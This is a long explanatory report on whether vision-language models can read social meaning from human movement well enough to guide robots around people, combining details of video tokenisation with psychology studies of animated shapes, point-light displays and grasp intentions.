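# Can AI models read social meaning from movement well enough to behave acceptably around people?

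## What the question asks and how models take in video

An observer can learn someone's intentions, state of mind or relationship with the person next to them from a step, a turn of the shoulders or a hesitating hand. This information is the movement's social meaning, and people use it to decide when to wait, yield, help or keep away. Robots now share hospitals, schools and pavements with people (Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao, 2026, *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation*), and some use AI models that take in camera images and text. Experiments are needed to show whether these models read social meaning well enough to behave acceptably around people.

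A delivery robot in a hospital corridor has to pass between two nurses who are talking, one near each wall. As it approaches, one of them takes half a step back and half turns. She may be making room and expecting the robot to come through. She may be ending the conversation, in which case she is about to walk into its path. Or the robot might have startled her, and it should slow down. A porter with a trolley would work out which it was in a moment, mostly without noticing the ambiguity.

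### Four steps from movement to action

The porter's moment contains four steps, and a robot can fail at any of them.

It first has to register the movement's kinematics, which are its measurable features, such as speed, height, path and timing. The nurse's half step is also biological motion, the characteristic movement of living bodies. A trolley that rolled back the same distance would move differently, without the shift of weight or the turn of the torso.

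The next step is to infer what she intends. Measuring her movement is not enough, because the same half step fits all the readings above. The direction of her gaze and her colleague's response help.

Then the robot has to recognise which social norm applies. A social norm is a shared expectation about acceptable behaviour in a situation, whether or not anyone states it. In the corridor, passers-by are expected not to cut between people who are talking, but also to accept room when someone makes it. Which norm applies depends on the nurse's intention, so a robot that misreads the intention will also choose the wrong norm.

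Finally, the robot has to act in time. If it recognizes two seconds late that she was making room, it will start moving just as she gives up waiting and steps forward again.

The robot is an embodied agent, meaning a robot, vehicle or simulated body that acts in a space shared with people. Observers cannot easily tell from an embodied agent's behaviour alone which step went wrong. If the robot drives between the nurses and annoys them both, it may have missed the half step, misread it, had no rule about conversations, or reached the right conclusion too late. Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. A robot that always stops two metres short of people may block the corridor, but it will seldom intrude on anyone, even though it has read nothing about them beyond their position.

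For this reason, researchers often test the earlier steps separately by showing a film and asking questions about it. The scores mean little without the chance level, which is the score that guessing would give. *Evaluating Point-Light Biological Motion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice questions with three options each, so its chance level is 33.33%. On a short test, even a score somewhat above chance can be luck. Someone guessing on thirty such questions gets ten right on average, but about one time in six gets thirteen or more, a score of at least 43%.

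### How a clip becomes input to a model

A video-language model takes in video frames together with text and answers in text. Its video input is closer to a stack of photographs than to a film, and several stages of processing have thinned out the stack.

A camera may record thirty frames a second. Software first samples a few of them, usually at a fixed interval, and discards the rest.

The software then cuts each remaining frame into patches, which are small squares of pixels. According to *Vision*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, each patch is 28 by 28 pixels and counts as one visual token. Tokens are the units in which a language model takes in its input. An image therefore uses ⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉ tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. A frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels uses 69 × 39, or 2,691 tokens.

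An encoder, a network trained on images, turns the patches into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent what the patches show. An interface then converts these vectors into a form that the language model can use alongside words. Kadambi and colleagues describe the encoder, interface and language model as the three main parts of such systems. One exception is the Google model presented in *Gemma 4 12B* (Susano Pinto, Steiner and colleagues, 2026), which has no separate encoder and takes in the visual data directly.

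Most systems also compress the video at some stage, because video produces so many tokens. Google tells developers to expect 258 tokens per frame sent to its Gemini models, or 66 at the low-resolution setting, and Google Cloud's *Video understanding* gives a default of 70 for some models. If 66 tokens were spread evenly over a frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels, each would cover about 31,000 pixels, or a square about 177 pixels on a side. With 258 tokens, the square would be about 90 pixels on a side. A nurse's hand at the far end of a corridor could fit inside either square. The comparison with Anthropic's 2,691 tokens is rough, since a token in one company's model may not carry as much information as a token in another's, but it gives an idea of how much fine detail could be lost.

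Finally, the language model receives the visual tokens in order, along with the tokens of the question, and writes its answer. No stage measures speed or direction directly. If the answer depends on how quickly the nurse stepped back, the system has to work that out from differences between still frames, either in an encoder that mixes neighbouring frames or in the language model itself. Kadambi and colleagues link models' weak results on MotionBench, an earlier motion test, to these stages, citing heavy compression that may lose information and shallow combination of frames over time.

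### How many frames the leading models receive

All of Google's Gemini models sample video at one frame per second unless the developer chooses another rate. Google warns that the default rate may miss details when motion is rapid.

The other two leading developers set no default rate, because their strongest models do not accept video files. The models covered by Anthropic's guide, including Claude Fable 5.2, take still images and use only the first frame of an animation. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra takes text and images but not audio or video, according to TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra*. OpenAI's page *GPT-6 Astra* lists video as unsupported for the preceding model too.

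Both can still serve as video-language models if a developer first extracts the frames and chooses which ones to send. Anthropic allows up to 600 images in a request, or 100 for models with a smaller context window (the amount of material a model can take in at once). Six hundred images cover ten minutes of video at one frame per second, or one minute at ten frames per second. Scaled down to 640 by 360 pixels, each frame would use 299 tokens by Anthropic's formula. All 600 would use about 180,000 tokens, which is affordable for a short experiment but expensive if a robot needs that many for every minute of an eight-hour shift.

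### A half-second gesture at one frame per second

In this example, the nurse's half step lasts half a second and moves her back 40 centimetres, and the software takes a frame at every full second.

If she starts 3.2 seconds into the clip, she finishes at 3.7. The frame at second 3 shows her in her old place and the frame at second 4 shows her in the new one. The model can detect that she has moved, but no frame shows her moving. The two frames show only that she covered 40 centimetres in at most a second, which fits a slow drift at 0.4 metres per second as well as the quick step at 0.8 she actually took. A drift might suggest that she is shifting her weight in a long conversation, while a quick step just as the robot arrives suggests that she is responding to it.

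If she starts at 2.8 seconds instead, the frame at second 3 catches her in mid-step, which shows her posture but not her speed. A half-second movement that starts at a random moment is equally likely to be captured in one frame or in none.

The next frame still shows the result of the half step, because she stays where it took her. But a brief wave that means "go ahead" can start and finish between two frames, and the frames on either side may be identical.

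Higher frame rates help because an observer needs at least two positions to estimate a speed and at least three to tell whether a movement is speeding up or slowing down. They also give the model more frames to process.

| Frames per second | Frames within a half-second gesture | Tokens per second of video at 66 per frame | Tokens per second of video at 258 per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 66 | 258 |
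| 2 | 1 | 132 | 516 |
| 4 | 2 | 264 | 1,032 |
| 10 | 5 | 660 | 2,580 |

A model can still pick up social information at one frame per second. A single still makes it plain that the nurses are in conversation, because they stand close and face each other. The model can also follow slow events, such as someone crossing a room to join a group. It loses information about brief movements and timing.

Since September 2026, Google has offered an alternative to the fixed rate. Doshi and Lučić (2026), in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*, describe a mode in which the model chooses which parts of a video to inspect and can resample them at a higher rate. One use they mention is catching split-second changes "easily missed at 1 FPS". Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list the mode among the features of Gemini 4 Neon, the company's November model.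 The mode should help when the question indicates where to look, as in "what did the nurse do just before the robot stopped?" It may help less when nothing in the question or the first pass suggests that a gesture took place. The search also takes extra rounds of processing, and Google still suggests the fixed rate for short clips when a quick response matters. A robot in a corridor also needs to respond quickly, and it has the further difficulty that its video is still being recorded.

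### Answers, plans and motor commands

So far the model has only answered questions. An answer like "She is making room for the robot" may be correct, but it doesn't make the robot move.

A planner turns what an embodied agent sees, and its goal, into a sequence of actions, such as slowing down, waiting for two seconds and then passing on the left. A video-language model can do this if its instructions ask for actions instead of descriptions. Other models produce motor commands, such as wheel speeds or joint angles, many times a second. Some vision-language-action models, trained on images, instructions and robot movements, produce motor commands from camera images. Description, planning and motor control need different tests. A model may explain the norm about conversations correctly but still, as a planner, choose to drive between the nurses. Even with a sensible plan, the motor commands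 can be wrong, for example if the robot passes on the correct side but much too fast.

For robots that move among people, Cai and colleagues recommend separating the model's job from the motion controller's. The model receives an image and a text instruction, and returns one or more of the following: an explanation in words, a score for each candidate path, a labelled map, a set of waypoints, or an action. A bridging module translates this output into quantities that a conventional motion controller can use. The controller then looks for the trajectory with the lowest weighted sum of penalties, including those for lack of progress towards the goal, nearness to obstacles and socially inappropriate motion. It must also obey hard limits, such as $d(x_k, \hat{h}_k^i) \geq d_{\min}$, which requires the robot's position $x_k$ at every future moment $k$ to be at least a distance $d_{\min}$ from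 the predicted position $\hat{h}_k^i$ of each person $i$. This separation also helps when large models are slow, because the controller can keep using the latest output until the next one arrives.

In the corridor, the model could lower the penalty for passing between the two if it infers that the nurse is making room, or raise it if it infers that she is leaving. But the scheme can also run when the model reads hardly any movement. In Cai and colleagues' formulation, the model's visual input at each moment is a single image from the robot's camera. The robot receives forecasts of where people will walk separately, as part of its other observations. It could therefore keep its distance from everyone because the forecasts are good, while the model contributes only what a single image shows. This makes smooth passage through a crowd weak evidence that the language model read anyone's movement.

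### Which models, and when

*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, gives a general ranking from 18 November 2026 that places GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of Gemini 4 Neon, which came third with 61 points. These are the strongest public models of December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 became available to Google Cloud customers on 9 November, GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November and Gemini 4 Neon came out a day later. The ranking reflects abilities such as coding, office work and visual reasoning. It does not measure how well a model reads social meaning in movement, such as a half step in a corridor.

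Most tests of that ability are older than these models. A September 2025 paper by Kadambi and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B. All were current or recent then, but newer models have since replaced them as their companies' best. A low score from that year is sound evidence of how those models performed on the frames the experimenters gave them. That score may not predict how newer models perform, especially those that now take in video differently, as Gemini does. A new model could do better because it infers more from the same eight frames, or because it receives frames from the half second when the important movement happens.

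## People watching moving dots and shapes

Anyone watching the nurse in the corridor sees her face, her colleague and the surroundings as well as her half step. These also hint at what she is about to do, so an observer who guesses right may have made little use of her movement. To find out how much people can learn from motion, psychologists made films that show almost nothing else.

In an animated-shapes film, simple geometric figures move in ways that viewers describe as purposeful. A point-light display shows only dots on the joints of a moving body. Researchers now give both kinds of film to AI models and compare their answers with people's, so it matters what the original experimenters asked and which answers they counted as right.

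### Heider and Simmel's film

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film by moving cardboard shapes across a lit glass plate and photographing them one exposure at a time. The film runs for about two and a half minutes. It shows a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving around a rectangle with a section that opens and closes like a door.

The large triangle leaves the rectangle and repeatedly bumps into the small triangle, while the disc goes inside. The large triangle then goes in too. The small triangle opens the door, the disc comes out, and they close the door with the large triangle still inside. The large triangle gets out, follows them twice around the rectangle until they leave the screen, and then strikes the walls until they break. Heider and Simmel used a few words that normally describe people in their own summary, because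 they thought a purely geometrical one would be too hard to understand.

They asked a first group of 34 undergraduate women simply to write down what happened. One described openings and circular motion, but called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described living beings, mostly people and in two cases birds. All 33 reported that the triangles fought, that the large one tried to get out of the house and that it chased the other two shapes. Nineteen told a connected story.

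A second group of 36 participants was told to treat the figures as people and answer ten questions. Asked what kind of person the large triangle was, 35 used a word such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully". Asked why the disc went into the house, 33 said that it was afraid or wanted shelter. They agreed much less about how the figures were related. Half saw two men fighting over a woman, eleven blamed the fight on the large triangle's character alone, and one saw a mother angry with her children for coming home late. The questions also influenced some of the answers, since "Why did the two triangles fight?" presupposes a fight. The first group's reports are better evidence of whether people see a fight, because nobody had mentioned one to them.

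Heider and Simmel then looked for the features of the motion that produced these interpretations. Viewers saw a blow when the large triangle moved up to the small one and stopped, and the small one moved off in the same direction at the moment of contact. The timing determined which triangle they saw as hitting the other. When figures moved in a line without touching, viewers could not use timing to tell whether the one in front was fleeing or leading.

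A third group, of 44 women, saw the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied far more. One described a prisoner and an executioner, another a husband and wife arguing over their child. In the reversed film, the small triangle and the disc move around the house behind the large triangle, and each viewer interpreted this in a way that fitted the rest of her story. Four said the two smaller shapes were chasing the large triangle. Five said the large triangle was leading them, and two of those five took it for someone showing a house to possible tenants or buyers.

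Heider and Simmel concluded that "we cannot read off the motivation from the movements themselves". Their film had almost no setting, but viewers relied on what little there was, along with what came before and after and what the other figures were doing, to judge whether a disc entering a rectangle was hiding, pursuing or obeying. Saxe, Xiao and colleagues (2004), in *A region of right posterior superior temporal sulcus responds to observed intentional actions*, likewise call motion cues alone poor predictors of whether viewers will see an agent. The brain region they describe responds to how a movement relates to its surroundings, not to the body's movement as such.

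### Dots on the joints

Triangles have no limbs, so these films leave out biological motion. The Swedish psychologist Gunnar Johansson isolated it in 1973 by reducing a moving person to bright spots at the main joints. Ten to twelve spots gave viewers a compelling impression of someone walking, running or dancing. A still from such a film looks like a meaningless scatter of dots, and viewers see the person only when the dots move. The display therefore tests the perception of motion more strictly than ordinary video, where a single frame can reveal what the person is doing.

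Viewers can recognise a person's action from the dots. According to *Social Perception and Interaction Database*, they can also recognise the person's mood and a range of physical characteristics. When there are two figures, viewers can use one figure's gesture to predict what the other will do and when.

The psychologist Valeria Manera and colleagues made a set of films showing two people, each represented by 13 dots. In a communicative film, one person makes a gesture, such as asking the other to sit down, and the other responds. For the control films in *The Second-Agent Effect*, the experimenters replaced the gesture with an unrelated action, such as a sneeze or a jump, that started at the same moment and lasted as long. The second person still sits down at the same point in the film, so viewers have to recognise the gesture to tell the two types of film apart.

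Manera, von der Lühe and colleagues turned the set into a test with five possible answers (*Communicative interactions in point-light displays*, 2015), and Manera, Ianì and colleagues extended it to several languages (*The Multilingual CID-5*, 2015). *Incidental visual processing of spatiotemporal cues in communicative interactions* reports recognition rates for 14 of the films, based on 140 viewers from seven language groups. On average, viewers correctly classified 90.4% of the communicative films and 87.0% of the films of independent actions. Guessing between the two types would give 50%. The rates for single films ranged from about 72% to 99%.

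These rates overstate how well people read the set as a whole, because the experimenters picked those 14 films for being easy to recognise. Other users of the set have also selected easy films. *Assessing the Recognition of Social Interactions Through Body Motion*, a study of patients with hearing loss, kept only films that at least 70% of healthy viewers had described correctly in their own words. This makes sense in a clinical test, which needs a clear standard of normal performance, but the resulting human score is weak evidence of how well people read movements as ambiguous as the nurse's half step.

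### The Frith-Happé films and their scoring

The Frith-Happé films, by the psychologists Uta Frith and Francesca Happé, come with a method for scoring viewers' descriptions, which are otherwise hard to compare between groups. In each film, two triangles move silently for 34 to 45 seconds, and the viewer then describes what happened. There are twelve films, four in each of three conditions. *Theory of Mind and Emotional Awareness in Chronic Somatoform Pain Patients* lists the standard names of the eight that have a plot.

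| Condition | What the triangles do | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Drift or bounce without reacting to each other | No plot |
| Goal-directed | React to each other's movements | Fighting, following, chasing, dancing |
| Mental-state | One tries to affect what the other thinks or feels | Surprising, coaxing, mocking, seducing |

The random films are there to catch viewers who see a plot in everything.

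Castelli and colleagues (2000) scanned the brains of six healthy adults as they watched the films. Their paper, *Movement and mind*, introduced the two scales that later studies have used or adapted to score viewers' descriptions. Intentionality runs from 0 to 5. A description gets 0 if it mentions no purposeful action and 5 if it presents one triangle as trying to manipulate the other's state of mind. Appropriateness runs from 0 to 3 and measures how well the description matches the film's script, which the raters know.

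In one film, the large triangle coaxes the small one out of a box. "Two triangles float about" would score low on both intentionality and appropriateness. "The big one is tricking the little one into staying inside" would score high on intentionality, because it describes influencing a mind, but low on appropriateness, because it gets the plot wrong. "The big one gets the little one to go outside" would score higher on appropriateness, because it is closer to the script, but lower on intentionality, because it mentions less about anyone's mind. The viewer may have understood the coaxing and not thought to mention it, but the intentionality scale measures only what people put into words.

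The adult means that researchers usually cite come from a second study by Castelli and colleagues, in 2002. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives these means as 4.3 for intentionality and 1.7 for appropriateness on the mental-state films, and uses them as a standard for AI models. None of the nine models tested met it, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Autistic adults in the 2002 study averaged 2.9 and 0.5. The two groups of adults scored alike on intentionality for the goal-directed films, so the difference was specific to the mental-state films.

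The typical adults scored near the top of the scale on intentionality but got little more than half the available points on appropriateness. They readily saw one triangle as influencing the other's mind, but were much less able to say which kind of influence the animator had intended.

Raters also have to agree on how to apply the scales. In *No association between alexithymia and emotion recognition or theory of mind*, two raters scored thirty transcripts with a reliability of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. In *Judging meaning*, two raters reached a kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, and they settled their differences by discussion. Small gaps between two groups of viewers, or between a model and people, may come from the scoring.

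### Newborns, infants and other animals

Adults might have learned to interpret moving shapes from cartoons, but newly hatched chicks have had no such experience. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, hatched chicks in darkness and then showed them point-light displays. The chicks preferred to approach biological motion, even when the pattern came from a cat. This suggests an inborn tendency to approach things that move like vertebrates, which would help a chick find its mother and learn what she looks like. The preference can hardly depend on reading intentions, because chicks that could read them would have avoided the cat's motion.

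Human newborns seem to have a similar tendency. Two-day-old babies look longer at a point-light hen than at a rigid moving object or the same hen upside down, according to the summary of earlier work in *Three Months-Old’ Preferences for Biological Motion Configuration and Its Subsequent Decline*. But they show no preference between a normal point-light figure and a scrambled one, in which the dots no longer form a body. So something in the way the dots move attracts them, whether or not they see a body.

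One result points the other way. When people draw or gesture, they slow down in tight curves, roughly according to

$$v = k\,\kappa^{-1/3}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\kappa$ is the curvature of the path and $k$ is a constant. In a bend eight times as tight, the hand moves at half the speed. Méary, Kitromilides and colleagues (2007), in *Four-Day-Old Human Neonates Look Longer at Non-Biological Motions*, showed four-day-old babies one dot that followed this rule next to one that broke it. The babies looked longer at the dot that broke it. Méary and colleagues suggest that it violated the babies' expectations. That is possible, but if longer looking can mean either attraction or surprise, these experiments establish only that newborns can tell the two kinds of motion apart.

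Babies begin to pick up social meaning from movement later. *A Longitudinal Investigation of Preferential Attention to Biological Motion* reviews studies in which 12-month-olds, but not 9-month-olds, responded when a point-light figure directed attention to something.

Infants show an understanding of goals earlier than that when they watch a real hand. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* describes a 1998 experiment by the psychologist Amanda Woodward in which babies of 6 and 9 months watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two objects until they lost interest. The experimenter then swapped the objects' positions. In some trials the hand took the old path to the other object, and in the rest it took a new path to the same object as before.

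An infant who had remembered the reach as a movement through space should find the new path more surprising. The infants looked longer when the hand went for the new object, even though its path had not changed, so they had apparently taken the reach to be about the object. But they could have only learned to associate the hand with one of the two objects. *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* addresses this possibility with an agent that approaches a single object by a detour. One group of infants sees a wall that makes the detour necessary, and the other group sees no wall. Both groups see the same path and the same object, so the association should be equally strong. The detour makes sense as an efficient way to reach a goal only when the wall is there, so the experimenters predicted that only the infants who saw the wall would be surprised when the agent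 later changed its target.

It is less clear how far other animals go beyond detecting living things. Schafroth, Basile and colleagues (2021), in *No evidence that monkeys attribute mental states to animated shapes*, recorded where rhesus monkeys looked during Heider-Simmel films. Humans rest their gaze on one spot for longer during films about mental states than during the other types. Schafroth and colleagues expected monkeys to do the same if they too attributed mental states to the shapes, but found no evidence that monkeys attribute them. Gaze is an indirect measure, so the monkeys may have understood more than their eye movements showed. Castelli and colleagues had speculated that the human ability to infer mental states evolved from an ability to make inferences about other creatures' actions.

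### Agreement without a right answer

A triangle has no intentions, so the 35 out of 36 viewers who called it aggressive were neither right nor wrong. Heider and Simmel said they were not studying correctness. The Frith-Happé films do have a script, but it records what the animator meant to convey, so a viewer who scores well on appropriateness has understood the animator.

Agreement among observers is still worth measuring for some purposes. If nearly all onlookers would call the way a robot approaches them aggressive, its designers should change how it approaches, regardless of what its software was doing. But predicting whether a nurse will step back into the corridor requires accuracy, which an experiment can measure only if the movements come from someone with intentions.

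In *Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone* (Barrett, Todd and colleagues, 2005), pairs of people in Berlin sat in separate rooms, and each used a mouse to steer an arrowhead around an otherwise empty screen. The experimenters gave them one of six intentions to act out, such as chasing and evading, or guarding and invading. A third person watched the arrowheads and guessed the intention, and all three earned a Deutschmark for each correct guess. Twelve other adults then watched 40-second recordings and chose among the six intentions. They were right 75% of the time, compared with 17% expected by chance.

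| Intention | Correct answers | Most common wrong answer | Average speed of the two movers (pixels per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chasing | 88% | Playing | 740 and 722 |
| Courting | 85% | Playing | 612 and 239 |
| Following | 79% | Chasing | 137 and 142 |
| Fighting | 69% | Playing | 661 for both |
| Playing | 65% | Chasing or fighting | 519 for both |
| Guarding | 63% | Playing | 398 and 516 |

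The 75% score came under favourable conditions. Barrett and colleagues had 240 recordings and used the 24 that earlier judges had found easiest. The players also knew they would earn money for being understood, so they had reason to exaggerate. In an earlier version of the study, with more detailed instructions about how to move and no payment, viewers scored only 49%, which is still well above chance.

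Barrett and colleagues checked whether the viewers were relying on conventions they shared with the players by taking a simpler version of the experiment to the Shuar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon. The 23 Shuar adults had hardly ever used a computer, and many were surprised to see dots moving on a screen. They scored 79%, while 40 German adults scored 80%, and the two groups made similar mistakes. This is good evidence that the ability doesn't depend purely on local conventions, but Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that two cultures are too few to show it is universal.

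The Shuar test used 20-second clips of four intentions and offered two answers for each clip, so its 80% is a weaker result than the 75% with six answers. If viewers either recognise an intention or guess at random, 80% with two options means they recognised 60% of the clips, and 75% with six options means they recognised 70%. Among German children who also took the two-option test, three-year-olds did no better than chance, while four-year-olds got 64% right. The word for chasing may have lowered the children's scores, since some asked what it meant.

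The speeds in the table suggest how viewers could succeed without thinking about anyone's mind. Someone chasing moves about five times as fast as someone following. In earlier work, members of the same team found that simple rules based on speed, turning, distance and heading could sort the recordings about as accurately as adults did. Barrett and colleagues leave open which cues people use. A high score on such a test could therefore come from inferring what the movers wanted or from accurately classifying how they moved.

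Accuracy also depends on who made the movement. In *Interaction Takes Two*, autistic and non-autistic people made animations that portrayed particular mental states, and then both groups tried to identify the states. The autistic participants' movements had more jerk, meaning their acceleration changed more abruptly. Non-autistic viewers were better at identifying the mental states in animations by non-autistic people, while autistic viewers did about equally well with both sets. The misunderstanding was therefore partly due to the non-autistic viewers. Autistic adults' low scores on the Frith-Happé films may also partly reflect a mismatch between the way they move and the animators' idea of what coaxing or mocking looks like.

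## People judging intentions from a reach or a grasp

Chasing and following differ so much in speed that viewers can distinguish them by watching two arrowheads move on an empty screen. The nurse's half step is harder to interpret because it looks almost the same whether she is making room or leaving. To study differences this small, psychologists usually film someone reaching for an object. A reach for a bottle can lead to pouring or drinking, and the experimenter can stop the film when the fingers touch the bottle, before the rest of the action shows which it is.

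Researchers have long disagreed about what a viewer can learn about someone's intention from a film of them reaching or grasping. Many think the same movement can serve many intentions, so only the setting can show which one the person has. Someone who raises a hand in the street may be hailing a taxi or swatting a wasp, and a man in a white coat holding a scalpel to someone's chest may be a surgeon or a murderer. Ansuini, Cavallo and colleagues (2014) argue instead, in *The visible face of intention*, that people's intentions change how they move, so an observer can see the intention in the movement.

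People move differently when they handle the same object for different purposes. Someone who grasps a disc to fit it carefully into place spends longer slowing down than someone who is about to throw it. People who grasp a bottle to pour from it extend their middle and ring fingers further than people who mean to move, throw or pass it. But these measurements come from infrared cameras and markers on the hand, and the cameras may record differences too small for anyone to notice.

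### Pouring or drinking

Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016), in *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, measured the movements first and tested viewers afterwards. They asked 17 people to grasp a bottle, either to drink from it or to pour water into a small glass, and recorded 512 grasps. Nine infrared cameras recorded the positions of markers on the hand 100 times a second. The researchers then calculated 16 features of the movement at ten points in each reach, including the speed and height of the wrist, the gap between thumb and index finger, and the tilt of the back of the hand.

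A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, assigned 92.3% of the movements to the right intention, so the movements did contain information about intention. But the classifier's task was easier than a stranger's would be. It was trained on labelled examples, and these probably included other grasps by the same person, because the test held back only one case at a time.

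Eighteen people who had not taken part in the recordings watched ordinary video of the reaches, filmed from the side. The clips lasted about a second and ended when the fingers touched the bottle. After each clip, the viewers chose "drink" or "pour" and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. They received no feedback on whether they were right.

Cavallo and colleagues scored the answers by the area under the curve, which is the probability that the viewer leans further towards "drink" for a randomly chosen drinking clip than for a randomly chosen pouring clip. Ties count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

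A viewer's answer and confidence together place each clip on an eight-step scale, from "certainly pour" to "certainly drink". An analyst can draw the line between the two answers at any of the scale's seven gaps. If only "certainly drink" counts as drinking, few drinking clips are counted, but few pouring clips are counted by mistake. Moving the line towards "pour" includes more of both. A curve plots the share of drinking clips counted as drinking against the share of pouring clips counted as drinking, for all seven lines. The score is the area under this curve, hence its name. Unlike the percentage of correct answers, it doesn't penalise a viewer who can tell the clips apart but tends to say "drink" when unsure.

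In the first experiment, the viewers saw 100 clips, and their average area under the curve was 0.608. This means that, given a random drinking clip and a random pouring clip, they ranked the two correctly about 61% of the time. That is reliably better than guessing, but the experimenters had chosen the 100 grasps closest to the average for their intention, so each clip showed a typical drinking or pouring reach.

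In the second experiment, 17 new viewers watched all 256 grasps in one half of the recordings, including the same 100. They did about as well as the first group on those 100, but over the whole set they scored only 0.531 and answered 51.9% correctly, neither of which differs reliably from chance. The other 156 clips showed the same people grasping the same bottle in less typical ways, and evidently told the viewers little or nothing about intention.

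To find out what the viewers had relied on, Cavallo and colleagues fitted a classification tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, to the answers from the first experiment. The height of the wrist 70% of the way through the reach mattered most. Viewers tended to answer "pour" when the wrist was less than about 14 centimetres above the table and "drink" when it was higher. The tree matched only 60% of the answers it had not been fitted to, but it predicted fairly well which clips people would get right in the second experiment.

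The experimenters then used the tree to pick 100 clips from the unused half of the recordings, choosing those it predicted viewers would find easiest. A third group of 17 viewers got 67.7% right, close to the predicted 69.7%.

That prediction concerned new clips and new viewers, so it is strong evidence that people use wrist height and a few related features. It is much weaker evidence that they can read intentions from everyday grasps, because the experimenters had picked the clips for which the viewers' rule of thumb happened to give the right answer.

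### Clearer successes and a failure to replicate

In 2011, Valeria Manera and colleagues reported that viewers could tell whether someone grasping an object meant to cooperate or compete. According to Ansuini and colleagues, viewers could still tell social from individual intentions when the display showed only three points of light, on the wrist, index finger and thumb.

Whether someone intends to cooperate or compete affects their reach far more obviously than whether they intend to pour or drink. Ansuini and colleagues describe measurements in which people who were competing moved faster than people acting alone and trying to be quick, while people who were cooperating moved more slowly than people acting alone and taking their time. A viewer could therefore do well at telling competition from cooperation just by assuming that competitors move faster.

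In 2013, Naish and colleagues asked viewers whether a person was about to eat an object or put it down. The two kinds of reach differed measurably, but viewers could not tell them apart from the movement before the grasp.

Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius (2021), in *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics*, used a more natural scene. Their 64 clips showed an actor's upper body, the table and a cup, as seen from across a dinner table. Four actors used four different cups and either drank from the cup or moved it. They wore hats that hid their eyes, because a glance at where the cup was going would have revealed the intention. Viewers saw each clip once, up to the moment before the cup left the table.

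Thirty people took the test in a laboratory, and their median score was 50.8%. This result was barely statistically significant, and a second analysis found no more than anecdotal evidence. The participants saw the rest of the action after every answer, so they could have learned from their mistakes, but they did not improve.

Rutkowska and colleagues then preregistered a repeat of the test and ran it online with fifty people, who were told to watch the arm and hand. The average score was 46.9%. They calculated that the data were 25 times more likely if viewers were guessing than if they could do better.

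The score was about three standard errors below 50%. The planned test was only for scores above chance, but guessing would seldom produce a gap that large. Some viewers may have noticed real differences between the movements and drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Since everyone saw the same 64 clips, a few misleading ones would be enough to bring the score below chance.

Arcuri, Ardizzi and Gallese (2025), in *Reading out bodily cues to predict interactions*, found that some viewers seem to get intentions the wrong way round. They filmed people grasping a wooden block either to place it on a stand or to pass it to someone across the table, and selected 96 typical reaches. Forty viewers, who saw only the arm, had an average area under the curve of 0.540, slightly above chance.

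Scores varied widely around this average. Twenty viewers scored above 0.55, thirteen scored close to 0.5, and seven scored below 0.45, often mistaking passing for placing and the reverse. Those seven tended to interpret fast, wide movements as passing, although the people who passed the block had moved more slowly. If forty people guessed on roughly 240 judgements each, three or four would score that low by luck, so some of the seven may have been guessing too.

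### Why the results conflict

Camera angle is one possible explanation. According to Rutkowska and colleagues, the viewers in the 2013 experiment did best with a front view, less well from the side and worst from above, though never well enough to predict the action. In *The role of perspective in discriminating between social and non-social intentions* (Ciardo, Campanini and colleagues, 2017), viewers could recognise a social intention in fast movements from the side, but did worse from the front. Arcuri and colleagues used both kinds of view and found no difference in accuracy.

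In *Observer-Agent Kinematic Similarity Facilitates Action Intention Decoding*, De Marco, Scalona and colleagues (2020) filmed an actor from above, supposedly the worst angle. The actor picked up a small cylinder and put it into a big box, a small box or a person's hands, which were open to match one of the boxes in size. Viewers saw the reach but not the target. When choosing between the two boxes, they were right 85% of the time, the highest score of all. Camera angle may affect which details a viewer can see, but it can't explain this pattern of results.

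The choice of clips explains more of the difference in scores. Cavallo and colleagues kept the people, the bottle, the camera and the question the same, but the score ranged from chance to 67.7% depending on which grasps they showed. However, Arcuri and colleagues also selected typical movements, and their viewers barely beat chance.

| Experiment | Choice | Camera | Clips | Result (guessing gives 0.5 or 50%) |
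|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cavallo and colleagues, first | Pour or drink | Side | 100 typical | Area 0.608 |
| Cavallo and colleagues, second | Pour or drink | Side | All 256 in one half | Area 0.531 (51.9% correct) |
| Cavallo and colleagues, third | Pour or drink | Side | 100 predicted to be easy | 67.7% correct |
| Rutkowska and colleagues, online | Drink or move | Across the table | 64 | 46.9% correct |
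| Arcuri and colleagues, arm only | Pass or place | Front and oblique | 96 typical | Area 0.540 |
| Arcuri and colleagues, with face | Pass or place | Front and oblique | 96 typical | Area 0.544 |
| De Marco and colleagues | Big or small box | Above | One actor | 85% correct |
| De Marco and colleagues | Small box or hands | Above | One actor | 73% correct |
| De Marco and colleagues | Big box or hands | Above | One actor | 58% correct |

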